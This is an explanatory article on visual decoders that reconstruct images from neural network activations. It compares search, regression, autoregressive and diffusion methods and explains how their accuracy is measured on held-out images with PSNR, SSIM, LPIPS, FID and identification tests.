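# Decoding images from a neural network's activations, and how the decoders are validated

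## What a visual decoder does and what its picture can show

A visual decoder turns a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into a picture. Researchers build decoders because people can't read these numbers directly, but anyone can compare a picture of a dog on a sofa with the photograph the network was given. They now use them on image models, models that combine images with text, and models that handle only text. However, the decoder is usually a trained network too, and its training leads it to produce pictures that look like photographs, so a picture can look convincing even when little of it comes from the activations.

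### Activations, layers and the two networks

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. An activation is the list or grid of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Many papers call this a "hidden state". The target network is the network whose activations someone wants to read.

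*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the sizes involved with CLIP, a widely used vision encoder (a network that converts images into numbers for other programs to work with). CLIP takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. It outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position, which is also 150,528 numbers. The equal size does not guarantee that any information about the image survived, since a list of 150,528 zeros would be just as long.

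In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an activation belongs to a layer and a position in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a running total, in which each layer takes the total so far as input and adds its own output. One component, attention, moves information between positions, so the activation at the word "animal" can contain information from earlier words.

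For an input image x, the activation at the chosen layer is h = f(x), where f is the part of the target network from the input up to that layer. The decoder is a second function, g, that takes h and returns a picture, g(h). A reading is this picture treated as a claim about what h contains.

Allakhverdov and colleagues ran 115,000 photographs through a vision encoder with fixed weights and trained a second network, g, to reconstruct each photograph x from its activation h. Training reduced the squared difference between the pixels of x and g(h). Other decoders search for a matching image or use an existing image generator, but the same notation applies to them.

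### Three claims that one picture seems to support

Suppose x is a photograph of a red car beside a hedge, and g(h) also shows a red car beside a hedge. It is tempting to conclude any of the following:

- Presence: h holds the information that the car is red.
- Extraction: this decoder got the red from h.
- Use: the target network relies on the red in h when it computes its output.

Whether a property is present in h does not depend on the decoder, and information theory makes this notion of presence exact. Let T be the property of interest, here the car's colour. The entropy H(T) measures in bits how uncertain T is before h is known, and H(T | h) measures how uncertain it is afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe, which is a small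 model trained to predict one property from activations, should estimate this quantity.

They also point out that the presence of information in activations can mean little. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence did. The same is true of a vision encoder that maps every image to a different h. The pixels of the photograph already contain "red car", so the presence of that information in h reveals little about the encoder. Researchers usually want to know whether the network has put the content into a form that is easy to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure.

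Extraction depends on both the activations h and the decoder g. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that a probe can score well by memorising patterns in its training data, in which case the score reflects the probe more than the network. Image decoders have more room for this because they must fill in every pixel, even where h does not determine it. The decoder prior is what a decoder draws when h does not determine the content. If every car in the training photographs was red, a red car in g(h) is no evidence that the decoder found redness in h, even if h does contain it.

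Whether a network uses the information in h depends on the layers after h. Belinkov objects that a probe's score ignores those layers, because researchers fit g to the activations without using the target network's output. Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, suggests that this omission matters. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked three such models over twelve benchmarks. The researchers could read the visual evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers.

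*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures a similar case, using 83 test items on which one model, Qwen3-VL, was insensitive to changes in the image. On these items, probes on the vision encoders of six models still distinguished altered images from clean ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy. Guessing would score about 50 percent if altered and clean images were equally common. The results show that h can contain information that a model doesn't use, but not how often this happens, because the study selected the items for insensitivity. Testing whether a model uses the information in a given reading requires an intervention, which means changing h and watching the output.

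### The data-processing inequality

Nothing computed from h alone can hold more information about x than h does. This limit, called the data-processing inequality, is written I(x; g(h)) ≤ I(x; h). It holds for any decoder that uses only h, even if the decoder is larger, is trained on more images, or draws random numbers, as long as those numbers are unrelated to x. A decoder that also receives the photograph's caption has another source of information about x, so its picture may hold information about x that h lacks.

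A decoder can still add detail, because the limit is only on information about x, and a picture can be full of detail that carries no information about x.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) decoded neural networks and also some older, hand-designed image descriptions, such as HOG, which records the directions of edges in each small patch of an image. They computed these hand-designed descriptions from greyscale versions of the images, so h contained no measurement of colour. The decoders still produced colour pictures. The colours were often right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees, but some areas, such as people in one example, stayed grey, and occasionally the colour was wrong.

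The decoder got the green right because grass has a recognisable texture, HOG records some of that texture, and grass is mostly green. So h holds some statistical information about colour, and the decoder learned in training to turn the texture into green. But two photographs of a lawn, one green and one brown, that differ only in colour and have identical greyscale values give the same h. A decoder without randomness must return the same picture for both, so at least one result has the wrong colour. The decoder's green is therefore a likely guess based on the usual colour of lawns, and it doesn't show what colour this lawn was.

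The same was true of brightness. HOG normalises absolute brightness away, yet the decoded pictures had roughly the right overall brightness. To check whether HOG still carried some brightness information, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder must have been inferring a plausible brightness from the pattern of edges. They also gave their decoders random activations that came from no image, and the decoders for the last layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, still produced somewhat realistic pictures. This suggests that a picture's realism is almost no evidence that the decoder extracted its content from the activations.

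Allakhverdov and colleagues claim that the quality of a reconstruction directly measures how much information the activations preserve. Taken literally, this is too strong, because part of the quality comes from g. Their comparison between encoders is better supported. They trained the same kind of decoder on the same photographs for two encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and the SigLIP2 reconstructions scored closer to the originals at all four image sizes. Both decoders had the same chance to learn what photographs look like, so the prior alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But SigLIP2 may preserve no more information than SigLIP, and only store it in a format that this type of decoder can use more easily.

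### A two-pixel example

In a toy example, an image x has two pixels, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target network adds them to get h.

| h | Probability | Images that give this h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | (0,0) |
| 1 | 1/2 | (1,0) or (0,1) |
| 2 | 1/4 | (1,1) |

When h is 0 or 2, a decoder can return the exact image. When h is 1, the images (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely, and no decoder can tell them apart. The image holds 2 bits of information, and the activation preserves 1.5 of them. Half a bit is lost on average because knowing which pixel is 1 takes one bit, and the activation leaves this undetermined half the time. The best possible decoder has to guess in those cases, so it gets the whole image right three times out of four on average.

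When h = 1, g could always return (1,0), which is sharp and looks like a real image but is wrong half the time. It could instead return the average, (½,½), a uniform grey that matches no image the network could have received. Training on squared error leads to the grey, because its error is always ½, while the sharp guess has an average error of 1. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders this way and call the result the expected pre-image, the average of all the natural images that could have produced h, weighted by how likely each one is. They therefore treat blur as a sign of what the activation doesn't determine, which a decoder that always returns sharp pictures doesn't show.

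The toy network also shows how the three claims differ. Suppose the rest of the network only computes whether any pixel is on. The difference between h = 1 and h = 2 is present in the activation and a decoder can extract it, but the network doesn't use it. When h = 1, the activation contains no information about which pixel is on, so if a decoder returns (1,0), the choice of pixel comes from the decoder.

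Several images can share one activation, and many activations can also lead to one picture. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image classifier, and searched for the image whose activation best matched the noisy version. In the lower and middle layers, they recovered the original image closely even when the noise had moved the activation a long way (a correlation distance of 0.7, where 0 means a perfect match). They propose to define what an activation represents by what a chosen procedure can recover from it, whatever caused the activation. This definition suits dreams and illusions, which are among their examples. It is awkward for checking decoders, because the content is then defined in terms of the decoder, and it becomes hard to tell what is present in the activation from what the decoder extracts. Keeping the activation,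 h = f(x), separate from the decoder's output, g(h), avoids the problem.

### Who uses decoders, and for what

Much of the work is on vision encoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues use decoders to rank encoders by how much of the image each encoder keeps. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, strengthen or weaken a single learned feature inside an encoder and decode the result. The change in the picture indicates what the feature stands for.

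With multimodal models, the input may be text. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, ask models that generate both text and images which continent the biggest land animal lives on. When they feed the activation at the word "animal" to the model's own image generator, it produces an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer mentions one. They also warn that the output of similar methods that produce words can follow the model's prior rather than the activation. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) describes a method for language models that turns activations into small images and then back into activations, so that the model can continue computing from them. Only some of the images resemble the concepts they should show.

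Privacy researchers use decoders to test whether activations leak users' data. Some services split a large model in two, so that the user's device runs the first layers and sends only h to a server. In *Inverting the Hidden*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked this arrangement on two vision-language models, assuming that the attacker has the weights of the layers on the device. They recovered up to 99 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's text, and roughly halved the image error of the strongest earlier attacks. If the server's operator can recover a private photograph from h, the photograph has leaked, whether or not the model uses it. The decoder must still extract the photograph's content from h, since a face that it made up leaks nothing about the user. Someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour also needs evidence that the model uses what the decoder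 extracts.

Whatever the purpose, a reading raises several questions before anyone should lean on it:

- How well do the decoder's pictures match images that played no part in its training?
- Would it have drawn much the same thing from a shuffled, mismatched or blank activation?
- If it states a confidence, how often is it right at that level, and does this hold from one image to the next?
- Does the picture, fed back through the network, reproduce h?
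- What would count as a correct picture when the input was text?
- If someone changes the activation, does the network's behaviour change as the reading predicts?

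## How activations are turned into pictures

Decoding methods differ mainly in how they fill in the parts of a picture that the activation h doesn't determine. Some search for an image that produces h when the target network processes it. Others train a second network on pairs of activations and images, either to predict one image for each h or to sample from the images that could have produced it. Some multimodal models contain their own image generator, which researchers can use as a decoder.

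### Searching for a matching image

Researchers were already inverting small networks by search in the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to a close copy of AlexNet. Their method trains nothing. It starts from random noise, runs this image x through the target network, and measures the distance between f(x) and h. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats this hundreds of times. The objective is

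x* = argminₓ ‖f(x) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λR(x)

where argminₓ means the image x that makes the whole expression smallest. The first term is the mismatch between activations. R(x), the regulariser, is a penalty on images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two such penalties. One keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images.

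The two-pixel network, where h is the sum of the pixels, shows what the regulariser does. If h = 1 and the search can give each pixel any value, every pair that sums to 1 is a perfect match, so h does not determine which pixel is brighter. If the starting noise is (0.9, 0.3), both pixels have the same effect on the sum, so the search lowers each by 0.1 and stops at (0.8, 0.2). The first pixel is brighter only because it was brighter in the noise. With a total variation penalty, the search ends at (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point, because the penalty is zero when the pixels are equal.

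The same thing happens with real networks, so Onoo and colleagues define the solution as a set of inputs. Shu (2026) points out in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that the starting image, the regulariser and the path of the search together determine which member of the set is found. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times for the same h to get different members. From the last layers, the search reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo as several flamingos or parts of flamingos, at different positions and sizes. This suggests that these layers constrain what is in the image more than where it is.

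The weight λ strongly affects the result. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between f(x*) and h, relative to the typical distance between the activations of different photographs. At the last layer, the error was 5.3 percent with the weakest of three settings and 8.5 percent with the strongest. They still preferred the strongest setting there because its pictures were easier to interpret. When they lowered λ much further, the activations still matched very closely, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. So these pictures are recognisable partly because of R(x), whose weight Mahendran and Vedaldi chose partly by looking at the results.

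With suitable weights, the search recovered the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. The images it produced from the convolutional layers, which keep a grid of positions, all stayed recognisable but grew fuzzier in later layers. The fully connected layers that follow combine information from the whole image into a single list of numbers, and the search produced parts from them that were similar but not identical to those in the original.

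Shu's own method replaces the search with a single backward pass through the target network. It estimates the activation at each earlier layer, using quantities computed from the original photograph as well as the selected feature. When Shu kept the feature but swapped the photograph, the picture changed. Because the picture depends directly on the photograph as well as on h, the data-processing inequality doesn't limit it to the information in h. This suits Shu's purpose of showing what a feature picks out in a known photograph, but the picture can't show how much of the photograph h preserves.

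### Training a network to predict the pixels

Dosovitskiy and Brox did the expensive work in advance. They ran the training photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through AlexNet and recorded an activation hᵢ for each photograph xᵢ. Then they trained a decoder g on these pairs to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(hᵢ)‖²

while AlexNet's weights stayed fixed. Each layer needed its own decoder. The one for the last layer takes in 1,000 numbers, converts them into a 4 by 4 grid, and doubles the width of the grid five times to reach an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Once trained, a decoder took about 5 milliseconds per picture, against a reported 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

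The best possible output under this objective is the expected pre-image, the average of the images that could have produced h. To see why, call it m. For a given h, the expected error splits into two parts:

E‖x − g(h)‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − g(h)‖²

The choice of decoder affects only the second part, which is zero when g(h) = m. The first part measures how much the possible images differ from one another.

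Whether regression beats search depends on which error is measured. Both papers compare their decoders with HOGgles, an earlier decoder built for HOG, the hand-designed description of edge directions. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the HOG descriptions of the original and decoded images, and found an error of 28 percent for their search, which minimises this error, and 66 percent for HOGgles. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared pixels instead, and found errors of 0.63 for the search, 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.24 for their own regression decoder. They note that this is to be expected, since only their decoder minimises pixel error.

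On AlexNet, the regression decoders produced pictures from the convolutional layers that looked much like the originals, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even from the final layer, the blurry pictures had the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced sharper pictures from these layers, but lost colour and position completely. Because the regression decoder recovered both across different images using only the final layer's activations, those activations must have contained information about colour and position that the search failed to extract.

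The decoder's prior could explain some of the correct colours, for example by making grass green. An experiment with an apple makes this explanation less likely. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, then decoded the final-layer activations. The decoder recovered the colours precisely. Blue apples are rare in photographs, so the prior alone was unlikely to produce one.

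AlexNet's final layer has one number for each of its 1,000 classes, and the network converts these directly into class probabilities. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that colour can be recovered from the probabilities alone. To find out which probabilities mattered, they set the five largest to zero in one test and all the others to zero in another. The quality of the picture depended mostly on the many small values and little on the top five. One possible reason is that a green apple slightly raises the scores of other green things, so the colour can be inferred from hundreds of small scores together.

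They also tested whether the blur arises because the activations are too small to hold an image, by training AlexNet's layers and the decoder together with reconstruction as the only goal. The decoder then reconstructed images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, so a layer of that size can hold nearly everything in an image. The extra blur with the ordinary AlexNet must come from its training as a classifier, which either discards detail or stores it in a form that the decoder can't easily use.

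Pixel regression is still in use. The decoders that Allakhverdov and colleagues train for recent vision encoders follow the same recipe.

### Inverting a transformer one module at a time

Training a separate decoder for every stage is costly for large networks, because each decoder has to go all the way back to the pixels. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, divide the target network into modules and train a small inverse for each one. If hⱼ is the activation after module j, and h₀ is the image itself, the inverse gⱼ learns to minimise

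E‖hⱼ₋₁ − gⱼ(hⱼ)‖²

Its training pairs are the activations before and after one module. To decode from stage 3, for example, the researchers compute g₁(g₂(g₃(h₃))).

For a network with p parameters and n equal stages, ordinary decoders that mirror the target network need about p(n + 1)/2 parameters in total, while the inverse modules need about p. On DETR, a transformer that detects objects, the modular method used 96 million parameters instead of 358 million and took 51 minutes per pass through the training data instead of 114. The reduction was small for ViT, an image classifier, where the researchers inverted only two stages.

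The modular method also produces different images from an ordinary decoder. With two modules, an ideal ordinary decoder returns the average of all the images compatible with h₂. The modular version first averages the compatible activations h₁, then decodes this average with g₁. The two results are the same if g₁ is linear, but neural networks usually aren't. For example, if h₂ doesn't record whether a bus is red or blue, the ordinary decoder mixes the two colours, whereas the modular one may turn the averaged activation into a bus of one colour.

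This fits what Rathjens and colleagues found. At the last stage of Swin, another image classifier, the modular decoder's pictures had a higher mean squared pixel error than the ordinary decoder's (0.029 versus 0.018), but they were classified correctly more often (46 percent versus 17 percent). The ordinary decoder filled gaps with grey, structureless areas, which keep pixel error low but remove the objects. On ViT, which preserves far more of the image, both methods reached 60 percent accuracy and the ordinary decoder had the lower pixel error. So the modular method seems to help recognition mainly where much of the image is missing.

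Decoded pictures can also show things that weren't in the original photograph. One photograph showed a person wearing a tie, and in the pictures decoded from DETR's later stages, the person also wore a suit. When the researchers kept only DETR's top class for each object in another photograph, something resembling a second person appeared beside a horse in the decoded picture. The researchers attribute these additions to DETR, suggesting that it has learned which objects tend to occur together. But the inverse modules also learned from photographs, where people in ties often wear suits, so they could have added the suit instead.

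Colour raises a similar question. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured a giraffe grey in an image, it appeared yellow in the reconstructions from DETR's later stages. They also found that recolouring images didn't affect DETR's detection performance, which supports their view that DETR largely ignores colour. The yellow doesn't show that DETR stores that colour, because DETR may store only that the animal is a giraffe, with the inverse modules supplying the usual colour.

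### Learning a distribution of images

A regression decoder returns an average without showing which images went into it. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a decoder to estimate p(x | h), the probability of each possible image given the activation. The training pairs are again activations and images, but the decoder now minimises

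−E[log pθ(x | h)]

where θ stands for the decoder's weights. The loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the image that actually produced h. Squared-error regression is a special case of this objective, in which the decoder assumes that the possible images form a bell curve around one central picture, with the same spread in every direction.

No one can list the probability of every image, so Nash and colleagues used an autoregressive model, which handles one pixel at a time:

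p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) · …

The decoder draws a sample one pixel at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, choosing each pixel given the ones already chosen. In the two-pixel example with h = 1, the first pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second must be the other value. If the decoder picked the two pixels independently, it would return (0,0) or (1,1) half the time, and neither sums to 1.

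The same loss gives a lower bound on the information in h, because I(x; h) ≥ H(x) − (average loss). A perfect decoder for the two-pixel network has an average loss of half a bit, so the bound is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, which equals the true information. Suppose an imperfect decoder instead gives (1,0) a probability of 0.9 and (0,1) a probability of 0.1 when h = 1. Its average loss rises to about 0.87 bits and the bound drops to about 1.13 bits, although the activation hasn't changed. A low bound can therefore mean either that h contains little information or that the decoder is poor.

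Nash and colleagues trained their decoders on three datasets of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Samples decoded from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the inputs. For the house numbers and objects, samples from later layers varied more, but the layer before the class scores still kept colour and the structure of objects. For the digits, even the class scores retained handwriting style and slant.

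The most useful comparison involved digits placed at varying positions and angles. One classifier used global pooling, which keeps the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the image and drops its location. The regression decoder returned a heavy blur, from which a viewer could tell that something was missing but not what. In the samples, the digit's position varied while its style and rotation stayed the same. The activation had therefore lost only the position, but the regression decoder blurred the style and rotation too because it averaged over all the positions.

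Pooling discarded an estimated 4.5 nats of information, or roughly 6.4 bits. This estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, one from each decoder, so it also includes any difference in how well the two decoders learned. The samples are better evidence that pooling discarded position.

### Diffusion decoders

Autoregressive decoders of this kind worked mainly on small images. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) used a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) to produce 256-by-256-pixel pictures. They wanted to examine self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels.

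A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, RCDM takes a photograph x and its activation h, adds random noise ε at a randomly chosen strength t, and has to predict the noise from the noisy image xₜ, the strength t and h. The usual way to write this objective is

E‖ε − εθ(xₜ, t, h)‖²

where εθ is the network's prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with h as an input throughout. RCDM's training uses no class labels, and the encoder's weights stay fixed.

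This is also a squared error, but the pictures are sharp. In the two-pixel example with h = 1, the best estimate of the clean image at the start is the grey (0.5, 0.5), as in regression. But the model removes only some of the noise, and the partly denoised image is by chance slightly closer to (1,0) or (0,1). The next estimate moves further in the same direction, and the process ends at one of the two images. Which one depends on the noise, because h only specifies that exactly one pixel is on.

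Bordes and colleagues drew several samples from the same activation and treated whatever stayed constant across them as information the activation contains. They compared two layers of self-supervised encoders: the backbone, whose output people use for other tasks, and the projector, a small network normally discarded after training. Samples from the backbone hardly varied, and even preserved an animal's pose and size. Samples from the projector varied much more. Each layer had its own diffusion model, so the decoders could in principle have caused this difference in variation. However, linear classifiers also did about 10 percentage points worse on the projector's output, which supports the conclusion that it holds less information.

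RCDM draws a realistic picture even when h contains very little information about the image. Bordes and colleagues trained it on an encoder that had made only one pass through its own training data. Given the activation for a picture of a parrot, the decoder drew vehicles in similar colours. The encoder had so far learned mostly colour and texture, and the decoder generated objects that matched them.

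A decoder can also produce a bad picture from an activation that contains the information needed for a good one. Bordes and colleagues tried RCDM on colour-coded maps of street scenes, which look nothing like the ImageNet photographs it was trained on, and it reconstructed them poorly. They then trained a new RCDM on these maps, keeping the same encoder, which had also been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the activations already contained the information needed to reconstruct them.

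Learning a distribution from photographs is also difficult because, as Bordes and colleagues note, the training data usually contain only one image for each h. The decoder therefore has to infer the range of possible images from photographs with similar activations. Regression decoders have the same problem, since they too average over images with similar activations rather than identical ones. A decoder with enough capacity could instead memorise the photograph for each training activation, and its output on those activations would then not show how it handles new ones.

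RCDM takes a single list of numbers for the whole image. *FeatInv* (2025) describes a diffusion decoder that takes the full grid of activations, so it can also use each activation's position in the image.

### Why a sharp picture can have a larger error

Regression and sampling produce different images when h does not fully determine the original. In the two-pixel example with h = 1, regression returns the grey (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. A perfect sampler returns (1,0) or (0,1) at random. Half the time it matches the true image and the error is 0, and the other half both pixels are wrong by 1, so the error is 1 per pixel. The expected error is therefore 0.5 per pixel, twice that of the grey image.

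The factor of two holds in general. Suppose x is the true image, x′ is an independent sample from the correct distribution p(x | h), and m is the average of that distribution. Both images differ from m by the same expected amount, and their deviations are independent, so

E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x′ − m‖² = 2E‖x − m‖²

When h does not fully determine the image, even a perfect sampler has twice the squared error of a perfect regression decoder. But in this example the sampler gets the whole image right half the time, and the regression decoder never does. The better choice depends on whether the user wants a small average error or a picture that could be real. The sampler's wrong pictures are exactly as sharp as its right ones, so users can't judge a picture's accuracy by its sharpness.

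Some regression decoders produce sharp pictures because their training also rewards realism. Nash and colleagues object that these decoders still give only one picture for each h, without showing the alternatives. In the two-pixel case, where (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely, a decoder that always returned (1,0) would have the same expected error as the sampler, but would never return (0,1), however many times it was run.

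The table lists what each family needs, what it returns and how it usually goes wrong.

| Family | Input | Output | What fills the gaps | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | h, the target network and a regulariser; no training | One image per starting point | The starting noise and the regulariser | Matches h but has the wrong colours or positions; looks unnatural if the regulariser is weak |
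| Regression | h, after training on pairs of activations and images | One image | The average of the possible images | Blur and grey areas that hide the alternatives |
| Modular regression | h, after training on activations from neighbouring stages | One image | Averages at each stage, decoded by the next inverse module | Typical objects or colours that were not in the input; higher pixel error |
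| Autoregressive model | h, after training on pairs of activations and images | Samples, with a probability for any image | Random draws from the learned distribution | Plausible but wrong details; hard to scale to large images |
| Diffusion model | h, after training on pairs of activations and images | Sharp samples, often at higher resolution | Random draws from the learned distribution | Realistic but invented content; poor results on unfamiliar kinds of image |

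## Measuring accuracy on held-out images

Sharpness is not a reliable sign that a decoded picture is accurate, so researchers compare decoded pictures with photographs that were not used to build the decoder. The score depends on which photographs they hold out and how they measure closeness. To interpret it, they also need to know what a decoder could score without using the network's activations.

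### Splits and leaks

Researchers usually divide their photographs into three sets. They fit the decoder's weights on the training set and use the tuning set (often called the validation set) to choose settings such as the decoder's size. Then they run the finished decoder on the test set and report the score. For example, *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) uses 20,000 ImageNet photographs for training, 2,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

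The test score is too high if the decoder has information about the test photographs that didn't come through h. This can happen when the training set contains near-duplicates of test photographs. A decoder could memorise its training set and answer each new activation with the training photograph whose activation is closest. Given a new photograph of a red car, it would return some other car. But if the training set contained the same photograph with a slightly different crop, it would return an almost perfect copy and seem to have extracted fine detail from h. Video frames cause the same problem when researchers assign them to sets at random, because almost every test frame then has a near-duplicate in the training set. Researchers should assign whole videos instead. A test set can also be too easy because its scenes resemble those in the training set, as happened with images reconstructed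 from brain scans.

Choosing a decoder's settings by their test scores also leaks information from the test set. If twenty versions of a decoder are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent chance, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the decoder's true accuracy. Choosing settings on the tuning set instead keeps this selection from inflating the test score.

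A careful split doesn't ensure that the test images are new to the decoder if it includes a pretrained image generator. The photographs in COCO, a popular collection of everyday scenes, come from Flickr, so they may be in the training data of a generator trained on web images. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics* also uses a decoder pretrained on ImageNet. Its 5,000 test photographs are new to the decoder only if they come from the part of ImageNet held out of that training. Testing on photographs taken after the generator's training data were collected avoids the problem.

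### Comparing a picture with its photograph

The simplest measure is the one that regression decoders minimise, the squared pixel error, averaged over all pixels (MSE). Papers often convert it into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A squared error of 0.01 is 20 dB, which means a typical pixel is off by 0.1. Each additional 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller.

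Both measures compare pixels at the same position. If a photograph shows black and white stripes one pixel wide, and the decoder's only mistake is to shift them by one pixel, every pixel is wrong by 1 and the PSNR is 0 dB. A plain grey picture shows no stripes but scores 6 dB, because each pixel is wrong by only 0.5. Small details also have little effect on either measure, even when they are important. If a misread number plate covers 0.1 percent of a picture and its pixels are off by 0.5, it adds 0.00025 to the mean squared error, which lowers a PSNR of 20 dB by about 0.1 dB.

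The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows x and y, it is usually

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Unlike squared error, SSIM heavily penalises a grey patch for lacking the original's pattern, but it still penalises small shifts. Many implementations use only brightness, so they miss colour errors.

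LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs the original image and its reconstruction through a pretrained network, often AlexNet, and measures the distance between their activations at several layers. The distances are weighted to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and captures texture, but it misses differences that its network is insensitive to.

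Another approach compares the embeddings of the original and decoded images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network such as CLIP uses to summarise an image. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It captures the subject of a picture well, but two different photographs of a dog on a sofa can also score highly.

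The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections. It runs all the images through Inception, an image classifier, and summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting activations:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Papers write rFID when one collection holds photographs and the other their reconstructions. Nothing in the formula pairs a picture with its source, so if someone shuffled the reconstructions and gave every photograph the wrong one, the FID would be the same. A generator that ignored h and drew realistic photographs at random could also score close to the ideal value of 0. A low FID is therefore poor evidence that a particular reading is right, for example when the question is whether one user's photograph has leaked. FID also depends on the number of images, so *Self-Reconstruction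 Dynamics* warns against comparing its values, from 5,000 photographs, with those from collections of other sizes.

### Identification tests

Identification tests use closeness to score each decoded picture as right or wrong. In the pairwise version, the decoder's picture g(h) is right if it is closer to its source x than to one other photograph, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. In the N-way version, the source must be the closest of N candidates, so chance accuracy is 1/N. If the source only has to be among the k closest, chance accuracy rises to k/N.

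The pairwise and 1,000-way tests can give very different impressions of the same decoder. Suppose the decoded image is closer to 19 of the 999 wrong candidates than to the source. The decoder gets 98.1 percent of the pairwise comparisons right, but fails the 1,000-way test even if the source only has to be in the top ten.

Accuracy also depends on which images are used as candidates. Suppose a decoder extracts only a photograph's category, such as "dog" or "car", and is tested on 1,000 photographs in ten equal categories. In a pairwise test, the other photograph comes from a different category about 90 percent of the time, and the decoder chooses correctly. It guesses on the rest, so it scores about 95 percent overall. In the 1,000-way test, it has to guess among the 100 photographs in the right category, so it scores about 1 percent. That is still ten times chance and would be statistically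 significant with enough trials. Using candidates from the same category would show that the decoder can't tell them apart.

### What a decoder has to beat

A decoder that ignores the activations h can still get a fairly low pixel error by always returning the mean training image, a brownish-grey blur. Its mean squared error is roughly the variance of the pixels. If their standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the error is 0.0625, which corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB. A decoder that scores 13 dB has removed only about a fifth of that error, which is clear only when its score is compared with the 12 dB baseline.

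The mean image does badly on measures that reward realism, so researchers need a different baseline for those. For each test activation, they can find the closest training activation and return the photograph that produced it. This photograph is sharp and often has the right subject, even though the method doesn't generate an image. If a trained decoder scores only slightly better, it may be doing little more than recognising the type of scene. Researchers can also look for the training photograph closest to each test photograph. If the two are almost identical, test data has leaked into the training set.

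### SigLIP against SigLIP2

Allakhverdov and colleagues used 115,000 photographs from COCO for training and kept another 4,000 for validation. They describe no third set, so any settings they chose using the validation photographs may have raised the scores slightly. This should affect both encoders about equally.

SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 has the same architecture, but its training also included writing captions, filling in masked parts of images and self-distillation, in which a network learns from a copy of itself. The researchers credit these extra tasks for SigLIP2's better reconstructions. However, SigLIP2 also trained on text in many languages, while SigLIP trained only on English, so the difference in data may have contributed too.

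Before decoding, the researchers rescaled the 768-number vector at each grid position to length 1. This reduces the effect of outliers, but it also removes any information that an encoder stores in the length. They then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each photograph and its reconstruction, once with a large CLIP model and once with a large SigLIP2 model. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher in every comparison.

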